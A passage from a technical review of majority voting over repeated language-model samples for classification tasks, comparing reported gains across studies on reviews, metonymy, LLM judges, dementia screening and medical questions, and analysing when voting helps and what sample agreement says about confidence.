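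### Restaurant reviews: five runs of a small model against one of a large model

Niimi (2025) reports a more optimistic result in *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference*. Niimi used Llama-3-8B to predict the star rating (one to five) from the text of each of 1,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, running the model five times per review with different random seeds and taking the median. Taking the median is similar to voting, but it avoids ties such as two votes for one star, two for two stars and one for three.

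| Model | Runs | Accuracy | Typical error in stars (RMSE) | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 74.9% | 0.562 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5, median | 77.8% | 0.424 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1 | 77.9% | 0.521 | 64.9 |

Niimi concludes that repeated runs of a medium-sized model are more accurate than one run of a larger model, and take less than half the time. The two approaches got almost the same number of ratings right (778 against 779), but the five runs had an 18.6% lower root-mean-square error (RMSE), which penalises large misses more heavily than small ones.

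The reported RMSE of 0.424 is hard to reconcile with the accuracy. If 222 of 1,000 ratings are wrong and each is off by at least one star, the RMSE must be at least 0.471. Half-star medians could explain the gap, since they count as wrong but miss by only half a star. They occur when an invalid response leaves an even number of ratings, and this would have to have happened on more than 50 reviews. The tie in accuracy is therefore safer to rely on than the RMSE.

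Voting improved on a single run of the same small model by 2.9 points, or 29 of the 1,000 reviews. The gain is probably real, since chance would be a likely explanation only if more than about 200 results had changed. But it doesn't show that five calls are necessary. The prompt asked for a single token and no reasoning, and Niimi reports neither the temperature nor a greedy run. One greedy call returns the most probable rating, and where the token probabilities are available, a program can calculate the median rating from that call. Some or all of the gain could be accuracy that random sampling had lost and voting recovered.

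### The same task with and without reasoning

Ghosh and Jiang (2025), in *ConMeC*, tested voting on one dataset both with and without reasoning. The task is to spot metonymy, the use of a word for something closely related to it, as in "the kettle is boiling", where "kettle" means the water in it. The dataset has 6,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and human annotators labelled one noun in each as metonymic or literal. One prompt asked only for the label. The other asked the model to identify what kind of thing the noun refers to, then reason through steps specific to that category. They sampled the reasoning at a temperature of 0.6.

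The table shows F1 on the metonymic sentences, which make up 29% of the data.

| Votes | Llama-3.1-70B, simple prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 63.3 |
| 3 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 64.4 |
| 5 | 54.4 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| 7 | 54.5 | 48.0 | 67.4 |
| 9 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 68.3 |

With the simple prompt, voting over nine calls raised the 70B model's accuracy by 0.2 points, as the theory predicts for a prompt that leaves no reasoning paths to sum over. With reasoning, the same model gained 5.0 points, although three votes added only 1.1. The smaller model gained about one point from three votes and nothing from more votes.

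The gain looks smaller when measured as accuracy, which rose from 78.1% to 79.4% for the 70B model with reasoning. Voting therefore added 78 correct classifications out of 6,000 sentences. Chance would not usually produce a gain that large unless voting changed the result on over a quarter of the dataset. The exact F1 gain for nine votes is less certain, because F1 rose by 2.3 points between five and seven votes, more than at either earlier step, and returns normally diminish as votes are added. Either luck or a mix of easy and hard items could produce this pattern.

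Even with nine votes, this model did worse than BERT, a far smaller model that Ghosh and Jiang trained on the labelled sentences. BERT reached 86.6% accuracy and an F1 of 75.2 on metonymic sentences, compared with an F1 of 68.3 for the nine votes. One call to GPT-4o with the same reasoning prompt reached 82.6% accuracy, though its F1 of 66.7 was slightly lower than that of the nine votes.

### LLM judges

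The metonymy experiment compared voting with a single random sample, so part of the gain might again be accuracy that voting recovered after random sampling had lowered it. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) included both a sampled and an unsampled baseline when they tested LLM judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. They asked three open models whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article, running each model three times with sampling and once without. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

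| Judge | One sampled answer (mean of three runs) | One answer without sampling | Vote of three | Gain over no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1 | 58.4 | 61.4 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8 | 69.3 | 72.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 | +1.4 |

For all three judges, a randomly sampled answer was on average slightly more accurate than the greedy one. Voting's gain of 1.4 to 3.0 points is therefore an improvement over a single answer, rather than a recovery of accuracy lost to sampling. This is the best evidence that three votes can help when there are two labels.

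The gain from voting is more certain for some judges than for others. The standard deviation between single runs was 0.5 points for the DeepSeek model and 0.32 for Qwen. For both, the vote beat the average run by about four to five standard deviations and also beat the best of the three runs. For Llama, the standard deviation was 2.06, and a lucky single run could have done about as well as the vote.

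Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also use voting in *Code-DiTing*, a system for judging computer code. They report that their judge with 1.5 billion parameters performs like a model five times its size. The judge was also trained on the reasoning of a much larger model, so this comparison doesn't show how much voting alone contributed.

### Do three votes amplify noise?

GPT-4o did slightly worse with voting in *Batch-of-Thought* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which used voting as a comparison for its main method, in which a model reviews several questions together. The experiment compared the most common of three answers at temperature 0.7 with a single answer at temperature 0. The model reasoned before answering in both cases.

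With voting, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 87.0% on Winogrande, a set of two-option questions about which person or thing a sentence refers to. On GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, it fell from 43.9% to 41.4%. Costs roughly tripled, from $1.92 to $5.71 on Winogrande and from $2.28 to $6.75 on GPQA. The researchers attribute the drops to sampling noise, which they say a vote over few samples amplifies.

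For two labels, the three-vote formula contradicts the claim that voting adds noise. Whether q is 0.7 or 0.3, repeated votes agree with each other 66% of the time, compared with 58% for repeated single samples. When q is 0.3, voting can lower accuracy because it produces the wrong answer more consistently.

With four options, three samples can also name three different labels. Let s be the chance that two samples of the same item agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the labels. The correct answer wins with two or three votes with probability 3q² − 2q³. It can also win a three-way tie. All three samples differ, with the correct answer among them, with probability 3q[(1 − q)² − (s − q²)], and a random draw picks the correct answer in a third of those cases. The sum simplifies to

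q(1 + q − s)

The gain over a single sample is therefore q(q − s). If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then s is 0.30 and three votes raise expected accuracy by 4 points. If the correct answer has 0.3 and the others have 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, then s is 0.36 and three votes lower it by 1.8 points. Because s never exceeds the probability of the most common answer, three votes cannot lower expected accuracy on an item whose most common answer is correct.

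A simpler problem with the experiment is that the vote and its baseline used different temperatures. Suppose that greedy decoding returns the model's most common answer. If each sampled answer to an item has a 70% chance of being correct (q = 0.7), one greedy call is right every time, but a three-sample vote is right only 78.4% of the time. The higher temperature adds noise, and a small vote removes only part of it. How much this matters for GPT-4o is uncertain. Song and colleagues found almost no difference between greedy and sampled answers for GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier model in the same family.

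Chance could account for both losses. The drop on Winogrande is about three questions out of 1,267. The drop on GPQA is about 11 out of 448, which would be hard to attribute to chance only if voting had changed the result on about 30 questions or fewer. It probably changed more than that, since GPT-4o gets most GPQA questions wrong and its answers are unlikely to be that consistent.

In another part of the same experiment, where each run included a round in which the model criticised and revised its own answer, three votes also raised accuracy, by 0.96 points on Winogrande and 0.75 on GPQA. These gains are no more certain than the losses, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a three-way vote amplifies noise.

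### Cognitive screening: when a few people decide the result

Small test sets make it especially easy to mistake luck for an effect. In *Large Language Model Adaptation Strategies in Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for signs of dementia in speech. The models read transcripts of people describing a picture and labelled each speaker as cognitively impaired or healthy. The researchers gave three small models example transcripts with explanations written by a much larger Llama model. They then took a vote over five runs, first at temperature 0, where the answers still varied slightly, and then at 0.5.

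On the 50 speakers in the validation set, voting at temperature 0 did not change Llama 8B's F1. It lowered Llama 3B's F1 from 78 to 75 and Ministral 8B's from 77 to 74. Raising the temperature to 0.5 made the answers more varied but no better.

The pattern was different on the test set of 71 other speakers. The paper reports that at temperature 0, Llama 3B rose to 72 and Llama 8B to 76, while Ministral fell one point to 67. At temperature 0.5, the Llama models scored lower and Ministral rose to 71.

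The size of the test gains is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. For Llama 3B, the results section reports a gain of half a point, while the discussion describes a rise from 66 to 72. The 66 appears elsewhere as the score for a different prompt, whose examples included the model's own explanations. For Llama 8B, the paper reports a gain of five points, to 76, but another passage gives 78 for a single run with the larger model's explanations, which would mean that voting lowered the score.

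These figures can't establish whether voting helps. With 50 speakers, of whom 27 are impaired, a single changed label moves F1 by one to two points, so a three-point drop reflects changed labels for about two people. The single-run scores also came from the prompt version that scored best out of several on the same 50 speakers, so some of their advantage was probably luck, which a vote over fresh runs would tend to remove.

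Even a test with almost 200 items can mislead. Bahuguna found that voting gave Qwen2.5-7B an average gain of 2.7 points on 198 questions, but the entire gain came from 47 of them. Before the main analysis, Bahuguna had set aside the other 151 to confirm hypotheses formed on those 47. On the 151, Qwen scored 31.8% with either one sample or 64, while Llama-3-8B gained about 5 points.

### Content moderation and social-science coding

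Several studies from 2026 use majority votes to moderate content or code texts for social science. Their votes come from different models or differently worded prompts, so the accuracy gains do not apply directly to repeated calls with one prompt.

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) covers harmful social media posts about US elections. A vote across three models generally matched the consensus of human annotators better than individual models did, particularly when the models came from different developers. Categories such as satire remained difficult. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a vote across models raised agreement with human coders by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A vote across the human coders raised it by 0.08.

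When people disagree about a text, a majority label is easier to agree with because it leaves out unusual readings. Some of those readings may be defensible, so a higher agreement score doesn't necessarily mean the label is more accurate.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), voting over ten rewordings of a prompt made the final labels highly consistent, with a score of 0.95 on the study's measure of agreement. But voting can also reinforce an error that most of the rewordings share, as it can with repeated samples of one prompt.

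### The results side by side

None of the experiments below used a model released in 2026, so they are weak evidence of how much the newest models would gain. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy unless marked otherwise, and F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is based on the square-root test where the number of items allows it, and otherwise on the spread between runs or the size of the test set.

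| Study | Task | Model | Samples (temperature) | Single-answer baseline | Gain | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | MedQA, four options | Flan-PaLM 540B | 11 (above 0) | No reasoning | More than +7 | No |
| Singhal and colleagues | PubMedQA, yes/no/maybe | Flan-PaLM 540B | 11 (above 0) | No reasoning | Negative | Unclear; reasoning may be the cause |
| *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* | PubMedQA | Med-PaLM 2 | 11 (above 0) | One run | +2.0 | Possibly |
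| Mirza and colleagues | True, false or unclear | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 5 (0) | One run, same temperature | Within about 0.5 F1 of zero | Yes |
| Niimi | Stars from one to five | Llama-3-8B | 5, median (not stated) | One run | +2.9 | Probably not, but a greedy call might match it |
| Ghosh and Jiang | Metonymy, simple prompt | Llama-3.1-70B | 9 (not stated) | One sample | +0.2 F1 | Yes |
| Ghosh and Jiang | Metonymy, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B | 9 (0.6) | One sample | +0.8 F1 | Possibly |
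| Ghosh and Jiang | Metonymy, reasoning | Llama-3.1-70B | 9 (0.6) | One sample | +5.0 F1; +1.3 accuracy | Unlikely |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Consistency of summaries | Llama-3.1-70B | 3 (above 0) | No sampling | +3.0 balanced accuracy | Possibly |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Consistency of summaries | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 3 (above 0) | No sampling | +3.0 balanced accuracy | Unlikely |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Consistency of summaries | Qwen3-32B | 3 (above 0) | No sampling | +1.4 balanced accuracy | Unlikely |
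| Yang, Jia and colleagues | Winogrande, two options | GPT-4o | 3 (0.7) | One answer at temperature 0 | −0.2 | Yes |
| Yang, Jia and colleagues | GPQA, four options | GPT-4o | 3 (0.7) | One answer at temperature 0 | −2.5 | Probably |
| Taherinezhad and colleagues | Cognitive screening, 50 validation speakers | Llama 8B, Llama 3B, Ministral 8B | 5 (0) | One run | 0, −3 and −3 F1 | Yes |
| Taherinezhad and colleagues | Cognitive screening, 71 test speakers | Llama 8B, Llama 3B, Ministral 8B | 5 (0) | One run | Conflicting figures for both Llama models; −1 F1 for Ministral | Yes |
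| Bahuguna | GPQA Diamond, four options | Qwen2.5-7B | 64 (0.7) | One sample | +2.7 | Possibly; no gain on 151 of 198 questions |
| Bahuguna | GPQA Diamond, four options | Llama-3-8B | 64 (0.7) | One sample | +4.0 | Possibly |

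## Do weaker models gain more than stronger ones?

Weaker models gain more from voting only up to a point. A very strong model has little to gain on a task it already does almost perfectly, so a somewhat weaker model usually gains more. But a model that is too weak for the task may gain nothing or lose accuracy, and in several experiments the strongest model gained the most.

### Why strong models might gain less

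Voting can add little to a strong model's accuracy because the model makes few errors. A model that is 98% accurate can gain at most two percentage points. The remaining errors also tend to be ones the model repeats in every sample, which voting cannot correct.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, repeated their errors on open-ended science and trivia questions. For each wrong greedy answer, the researchers drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 and checked whether all of them meant the same as the greedy answer. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while errors that repeated every time stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The same should hold for labels,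 where there are fewer possible wrong answers.

Strong models also repeat their correct answers more often. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning, compares each model's accuracy with the share of questions it gets right reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking had an accuracy of 80.3% and got 74.0% of questions right reliably, a ratio of 0.92. GPT-4o Mini had 39.7% and 24.0%, a ratio of 0.61. Voting therefore has less randomness to remove from the stronger model's answers.

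Accuracy and reliability are only loosely related, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%), but its reliable share was 16.3 points below its accuracy, compared with 7.7 points for GPT-5.4.

### Two invented models

The argument does not cover models that are wrong more often than right. Suppose a strong model and a very weak one each classify 1,000 items using two possible labels. The table compares them with the model from the earlier 1,000-item example.

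| Model | Items | One sample | Three votes | Change | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 950 at q = 0.995, 50 at q = 0.05 | 94.8% | 95.0% | +0.25 | 95.0% |
| Earlier example | 800 at q = 0.98, 100 at q = 0.7, 100 at q = 0.3 | 88.4% | 89.9% | +1.5 | 90.0% |
| Very weak | 1,000 at q = 0.45 | 45.0% | 42.5% | −2.5 | 0% |

The strong model's results fit the argument. On its 950 easy items, a single sample per item gets about five wrong, and voting corrects nearly all of them. On the 50 hard items, a single sample per item gets two or three right by luck, and voting makes most of those answers wrong. The net gain is two or three correct answers out of 1,000.

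The very weak model has the most errors to correct, but voting lowers its accuracy because each sample is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This is an extreme case, since 45% accuracy is worse than random guessing between two evenly balanced labels. If each sample instead had a 0.55 chance of being correct (q = 0.55) on every item, three votes would raise accuracy by 2.5 points rather than lower it by that amount.

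Voting is more likely to help a weak model when there are more labels, because its errors can be split among them. With four labels, q = 0.45 and errors spread evenly over the other three, three votes add 6.6 points. Scattered errors may also explain why the tiny models that Yang and colleagues tested on open-ended mathematics problems gained from voting in seven of eight settings.

### Gemini 2.5

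In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Chiyan Loo argues against voting with strong models. Loo tested two Google models, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks with open answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points when samples increased from one to 20. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Pro scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15.

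These results show that gains are small when accuracy is already near its maximum, but they do not show that the stronger model gained less. Pro gained more than Flash-Lite, although the two were tested on different benchmarks. Voting over three samples removed three fifths of Pro's errors, and voting over 15 removed four fifths, so most of its errors did not repeat in every sample. Loo ran Flash-Lite on only 250 items, so its gain was a single question, and Pro's was at most eight problems.

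Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 10 samples and dipped after 15, and attributes the dip to extra samples adding noise to problems the model already solves. Counting votes would not have this effect, but Loo instead had a second model read the responses and pick the most consistent answer, and that model could make mistakes. The dip could also be due to chance, or to harder problems on which the most common answer was wrong.

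### Medical questions: the ranking reverses

Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026), in *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, provide the clearest evidence against a simple rule linking a model's strength to its gain from voting. They tested Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, along with the MedGemma versions of the two larger models, which had further medical training. Each question had two to four fixed answer options. They compared a direct answer, a single chain of thought, and a vote over five chains.

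The table shows accuracy with one chain and with five votes, with the gain in brackets. MIRAGE has 7,663 medical questions. PubMedQA has 1,000 research questions, which the models answered with and without the abstract of the relevant paper. The licensing exam has 655 questions from Israeli medical board exams.

| Model | MIRAGE, no text | PubMedQA, with abstract | PubMedQA, no abstract | Licensing exam, no text |
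|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 61.7 → 76.9 (+15.2) | 77.4 → 75.2 (−2.2) | 35.3 → 42.1 (+6.8) | 54.5 → 57.3 (+2.8) |
| Gemma 27B | 58.4 → 61.2 (+2.8) | 68.4 → 70.1 (+1.7) | 18.1 → 22.3 (+4.2) | 53.6 → 52.1 (−1.5) |
| MedGemma 4B | 46.6 → 49.2 (+2.6) | 56.2 → 74.3 (+18.1) | 24.2 → 32.5 (+8.3) | 36.9 → 37.0 (+0.1) |
| Gemma 4B | 40.2 → 41.7 (+1.5) | 64.7 → 70.1 (+5.4) | 20.1 → 23.9 (+3.8) | 34.0 → 37.6 (+3.6) |
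| Gemma 1B | 27.7 → 27.3 (−0.4) | 58.6 → 63.1 (+4.5) | 18.0 → 33.7 (+15.7) | 21.5 → 31.2 (+9.7) |

On MIRAGE, the gain shrank steadily from the strongest model to the weakest. MedGemma 27B gained 15.2 points, far more than chance could produce on 7,663 questions, while Gemma 1B gained nothing. On PubMedQA with the abstract, only the strongest model did not gain. It answered 22 fewer of the 1,000 questions correctly, which is within the margin of error.

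Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula attribute the reversal to how much the models must rely on their own medical knowledge. Without supporting text, a model has to draw on that knowledge, and only a capable one produces several valid lines of reasoning that reach the correct answer. With the abstract in the prompt, even a small model can find the answer. It sometimes misreads the text, but voting filters out the misreadings.

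On MIRAGE, where most questions have four options, Gemma 1B was right 27.7% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On most questions, it had no preference for the correct answer that voting could strengthen. On PubMedQA, the abstract probably raised q above one half for many questions without making the small model reliable. MedGemma 27B may have interpreted the abstract in much the same way each time, and in that case it would repeat its errors.

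This account is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the text, because MIRAGE and PubMedQA contain mostly different questions. The fair comparison is between the two PubMedQA columns, which only partly support the account. Removing the abstract turned MedGemma 27B's loss into a gain of 6.8 points, as the account predicts. But it also raised Gemma 1B's gain from 4.5 points to 15.7, whereas the account predicts a fall.

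Temperature may account for part of this. The single chains ran at temperature 0.2 and the votes at 0.7, and the study reports no result for a single chain at 0.7. Without the abstract, Gemma 1B's single chain scored 18.0%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among yes, no and maybe, so the model must have strongly favoured wrong answers. Five votes raised the score to 33.7%. The higher temperature alone could have produced much of that gain by spreading the answers more evenly.

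The 18.1-point gain for MedGemma 4B is also hard to explain by voting alone. Suppose that each vote had the same 56.2% average accuracy as the single chain. Voting would help most if wrong answers were split evenly between the two wrong options and the model were either always wrong on a question or right about 62% of the time. Five votes would then reach about 72% accuracy. The reported figure is 74.3%, so either the votes were individually more accurate than the single chain or chance helped, and probably both.

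### Direct answer or chain of thought as the baseline

The ranking of the models also depends on which single answer is used as the baseline. Here are the gains from the same votes over a direct answer without reasoning.

| Model | MIRAGE, no text | PubMedQA, with abstract | PubMedQA, no abstract | Licensing exam, no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | +17.0 | +0.5 | −1.2 | +9.2 |
| Gemma 27B | +5.9 | +10.1 | +1.1 | +4.0 |
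| MedGemma 4B | +2.0 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 4B | −2.4 | +9.8 | −0.3 | +1.9 |
| Gemma 1B | −7.3 | +4.6 | −6.5 | +2.8 |

On the licensing exam, Gemma 1B gained the most from voting over a single chain (9.7 points), but MedGemma 27B gained the most over a direct answer (9.2 points). On PubMedQA without the abstract, voting raised Gemma 1B's score 15.7 points above a single chain but left it 6.5 points below a direct answer. With the abstract, MedGemma 4B gained 18.1 points over a single chain but only 1.2 over a direct answer.

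This is because asking for reasoning often made the small models worse. With reasoning, Gemma 1B's score fell by 6.9 points on MIRAGE, 6.9 on the licensing exam and 22.2 on PubMedQA without the abstract. Much of the improvement from voting, compared with a single chain, only made up for that loss, as with PaLM-540B on e-SNLI and RTE.

When voting is compared with the better of the two single calls, the pattern still reverses between benchmarks, but the gains for weaker models are smaller. On MIRAGE, voting added 15.2 points for MedGemma 27B, 2.8 for Gemma 27B and 2.0 for MedGemma 4B, but subtracted 2.4 for Gemma 4B and 7.3 for Gemma 1B. On PubMedQA with the abstract, Gemma 4B and Gemma 1B gained the most, with 5.4 and 4.5 points.

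### Model size in the 2022 experiments

When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting, they found that smaller models generally gained less from it in arithmetic; the idea that voting mainly helps weak models came later. Their smallest model, UL2, gained 3 to 7 points across six sets of problems, while the larger LaMDA gained 9 to 24. Smaller versions of LaMDA also gained less than larger ones, which the researchers attributed to abilities such as arithmetic appearing only once a model is large enough.

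Their results on questions with fixed options are more mixed. Each cell shows the accuracy of one greedy chain of thought, with the gain from 40 votes in brackets.

| Model | StrategyQA (yes/no) | AQuA (five options) | CommonsenseQA (five options) | ARC-challenge (mostly four options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20B | 53.3 (+1.6) | 23.6 (+3.3) | 51.4 (+4.3) | 42.9 (+6.6) |
| LaMDA, 137B | 65.4 (+2.4) | 17.7 (+9.1) | 57.9 (+5.2) | 55.1 (+4.7) |
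| GPT-3, earlier version | 56.7 (+5.0) | 18.9 (+6.7) | 46.6 (+8.3) | 43.1 (+10.6) |
| GPT-3, later version | 73.4 (+6.4) | 39.8 (+12.2) | 79.0 (+2.5) | 83.6 (+3.9) |
| PaLM, 540B | 75.3 (+6.3) | 35.8 (+12.5) | 79.0 (+1.7) | 85.2 (+3.5) |

The two versions of GPT-3 show the pattern best. On CommonsenseQA and ARC-challenge, the earlier, weaker version gained much more. It was well above chance on both, while the later version was already near 80%. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems that were hard for every model, the later version gained almost twice as much, and the weaker models scored at about chance. On StrategyQA, UL2 was barely better than a coin toss and gained the least.

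Gains were therefore largest where a model scored well above chance but still made many errors. LaMDA's 9.1-point gain on AQuA is an exception, because its greedy score was slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. Part of that gain may be due to the unusually low baseline.

### Reasoning models

Many newer models are reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They are usually stronger than ordinary models on difficult questions, so they offer another way to test whether weaker models gain more from voting.

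*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary models could match reasoning models by using more samples. It compared models including Llama-3.3-70B and a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using tasks in mathematics, programming and GPQA. Even with 256 samples, the ordinary models were less accurate than the reasoning models.

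Two such models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model. Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with two other reasoning models and two non-reasoning ones. Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 0.6.

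On MATH-500, eight votes added an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning setups and 3.5 points for the four without reasoning. Althoubi rejects this difference as strong evidence that weaker models gain more. The reasoning models started at 95 to 96%, so they had much less room to improve, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

Both measures are useful. The share of errors removed shows how well voting corrects the errors a model makes, while the gain in percentage points shows how much accuracy a user gets by paying for extra calls. Models near the accuracy ceiling have few points left to gain. The ordinary models gained more from voting but were still not the better choice, because with eight votes they reached 88 to 92%, below a single answer from any of the reasoning models.

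On multiple-choice questions, the raw gains of the weaker, ordinary models were not consistently larger than those of the reasoning models. The ordinary models gained more on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of general knowledge, but less on GPQA Diamond (3.5 points against 5.3). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the difference there is fewer than four questions per model and shows only that the weaker models had no clear advantage.

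Althoubi's comparison of the two Qwen3 modes suggests why. The table shows the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, and the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match.

| Model and test | Mostly wrong, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Wrong answers match, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 47.0% | 33.9% | 65.0% | 77.1% |
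| Qwen3-32B, GPQA Diamond | 38.8% | 27.3% | 60.9% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 21.4% | 15.0% | 60.1% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU-Pro | 18.6% | 11.4% | 59.0% | 77.1% |

Reasoning reduced the number of questions that the model usually got wrong, so voting had fewer chances to do harm. But its remaining mistakes were more likely to be identical, which makes it harder for a correct answer to win with less than half the votes. Althoubi concludes that these effects roughly cancel out.

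The second effect remains when both modes are compared on the same questions. Among questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. It is less certain that this makes voting less accurate. When only a minority of samples were correct, the right answer still won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

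The MMLU-Pro figures also show that a long list of labels does little to keep wrong answers from matching. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, two wrong answers would match 11% of the time, but they matched 59 to 77% of the time.

Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, found that the effect of voting differed widely even among leading models of the same generation. On 100 school mathematics problems, voting over five answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90% but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. These results deserve little weight, because single-answer scores of 78% are oddly low for such models on problems this easy. Mehta limited responses to 1,024 tokens and, when no clear final answer appeared, used the last number in the text. Some errors may therefore come from truncated or misread responses, and voting may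 have helped by outvoting those.

### What the gain depends on

A model's general strength is a poor predictor of how much it gains from voting. MedGemma 27B and Gemma 27B have the same architecture and size, and they scored only 3.3 points apart on MIRAGE with one chain of thought, but five votes added 15.2 points for one and 2.8 for the other. Classification experiments with other models also gave mixed results. The larger Llama model gained more than the smaller one in Ghosh and Jiang's metonymy task, while the most accurate of Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges gained the least. Liu found that single-call accuracy did not predict which models would gain more on two binary classification tests.

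A model's gain from voting depends on how many items it usually but not always gets right, compared with how many it usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) divides a set of real decisions by whether the model was usually right. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged a coding agent's work nine times against each of a list of yes/no criteria. It was right more often than not on 80.2% of the criteria, and seven votes brought accuracy on those to 99.6%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three and 2.4% with seven.

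The example uses the same nine runs both to sort the criteria and to measure the votes, which exaggerates the contrast. The second group consists of criteria on which most of the nine judgments were wrong, so a vote of all nine is always wrong there. The example still shows why voting carries little risk for a fairly strong model. The model was so rarely right on the second group that losing all of those correct judgments would lower overall accuracy by only about two points.

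A model's strength is only a rough guide to how much voting will help. As a model improves, it goes from usually wrong to usually right on hard items, so voting can then correct its occasional errors. It also becomes so reliable on easier items that voting has nothing left to correct. Switching to a better model can therefore raise or lower the gain from voting, depending on whether the task is mostly hard or easy for that model.

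## What does agreement among the samples say about certainty?

Many systems treat agreement among the samples as a confidence score. For example, a shop could accept a label whenever three samples agree on it and send the other messages to an employee. Whether this works depends on what "certain" means. A label is repeatable if running the same procedure again would produce it, and correct if it matches the truth. A measured accuracy is stable if a second run on the same test set would give a similar figure.

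Voting can improve repeatability and stability even where it leaves accuracy unchanged. The table shows this for the earlier two-label example of 1,000 items and for its 200 hard items, half of which have q = 0.7 and half q = 0.3.

| | All items, one sample | All items, three votes | Hard items, one sample | Hard items, three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two runs give an item the same label | 88.5% | 93.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% |
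| Accuracy | 88.4% | 89.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy between runs | 0.76 points | 0.59 points | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |

On the hard items, the labels look more dependable after voting without being any better.

Repeatability also holds only for the same prompt. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, compared votes by GPT-4.1-mini on 178 four-option science questions, with 50 samples per vote. Each pair of votes used prompts written by two different students, in an experiment described in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). The two votes had different winners in 40% of the pairs. Even when one vote had at least 98% agreement, the other had a different winner 17% of the time.

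A stable accuracy figure is useful for comparing systems. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula repeated their five-sample votes on medical questions, and accuracy varied by only about half a point between repetitions. Single runs can mislead when models perform similarly. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, four models each answered 200 open questions ten times, and a ranking based on one run per question was wrong 29.3% of the time. To compare models that will each make one call in use, a tester can average the accuracy of several runs. This is better than voting, which changes what the test measures.

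Stability between runs also doesn't reflect the variation that comes from which items happen to be in the test set. For 1,000 items drawn at random from a population like the one in the example, the standard deviation of measured accuracy is about 1.01 points with one sample and 0.95 with three votes, so voting barely reduces the uncertainty about accuracy on new texts.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

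In the 1,000-item example, a three-sample vote divides the items as follows.

| | Items | Correct after the vote | Wrong after the vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three samples agree | 827 | 790 | 37 | 95.5% |
| Two agree and one differs | 173 | 109 | 64 | 63.0% |
| Total | 1,000 | 899 | 101 | 89.9% |

A person who checked the 173 split items without making mistakes would fix about 64 of the 101 errors and raise accuracy to 96.3%. Checking 173 random items would fix only about 17. The other 37 errors are on items where the vote was unanimous, so checking split items would miss them. Almost all of them are among the 100 items with q = 0.3, where all three samples are wrong about a third of the time.

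For any two-label dataset, the accuracy of unanimous three-sample votes is

Σ q³ / Σ [q³ + (1 − q)³]

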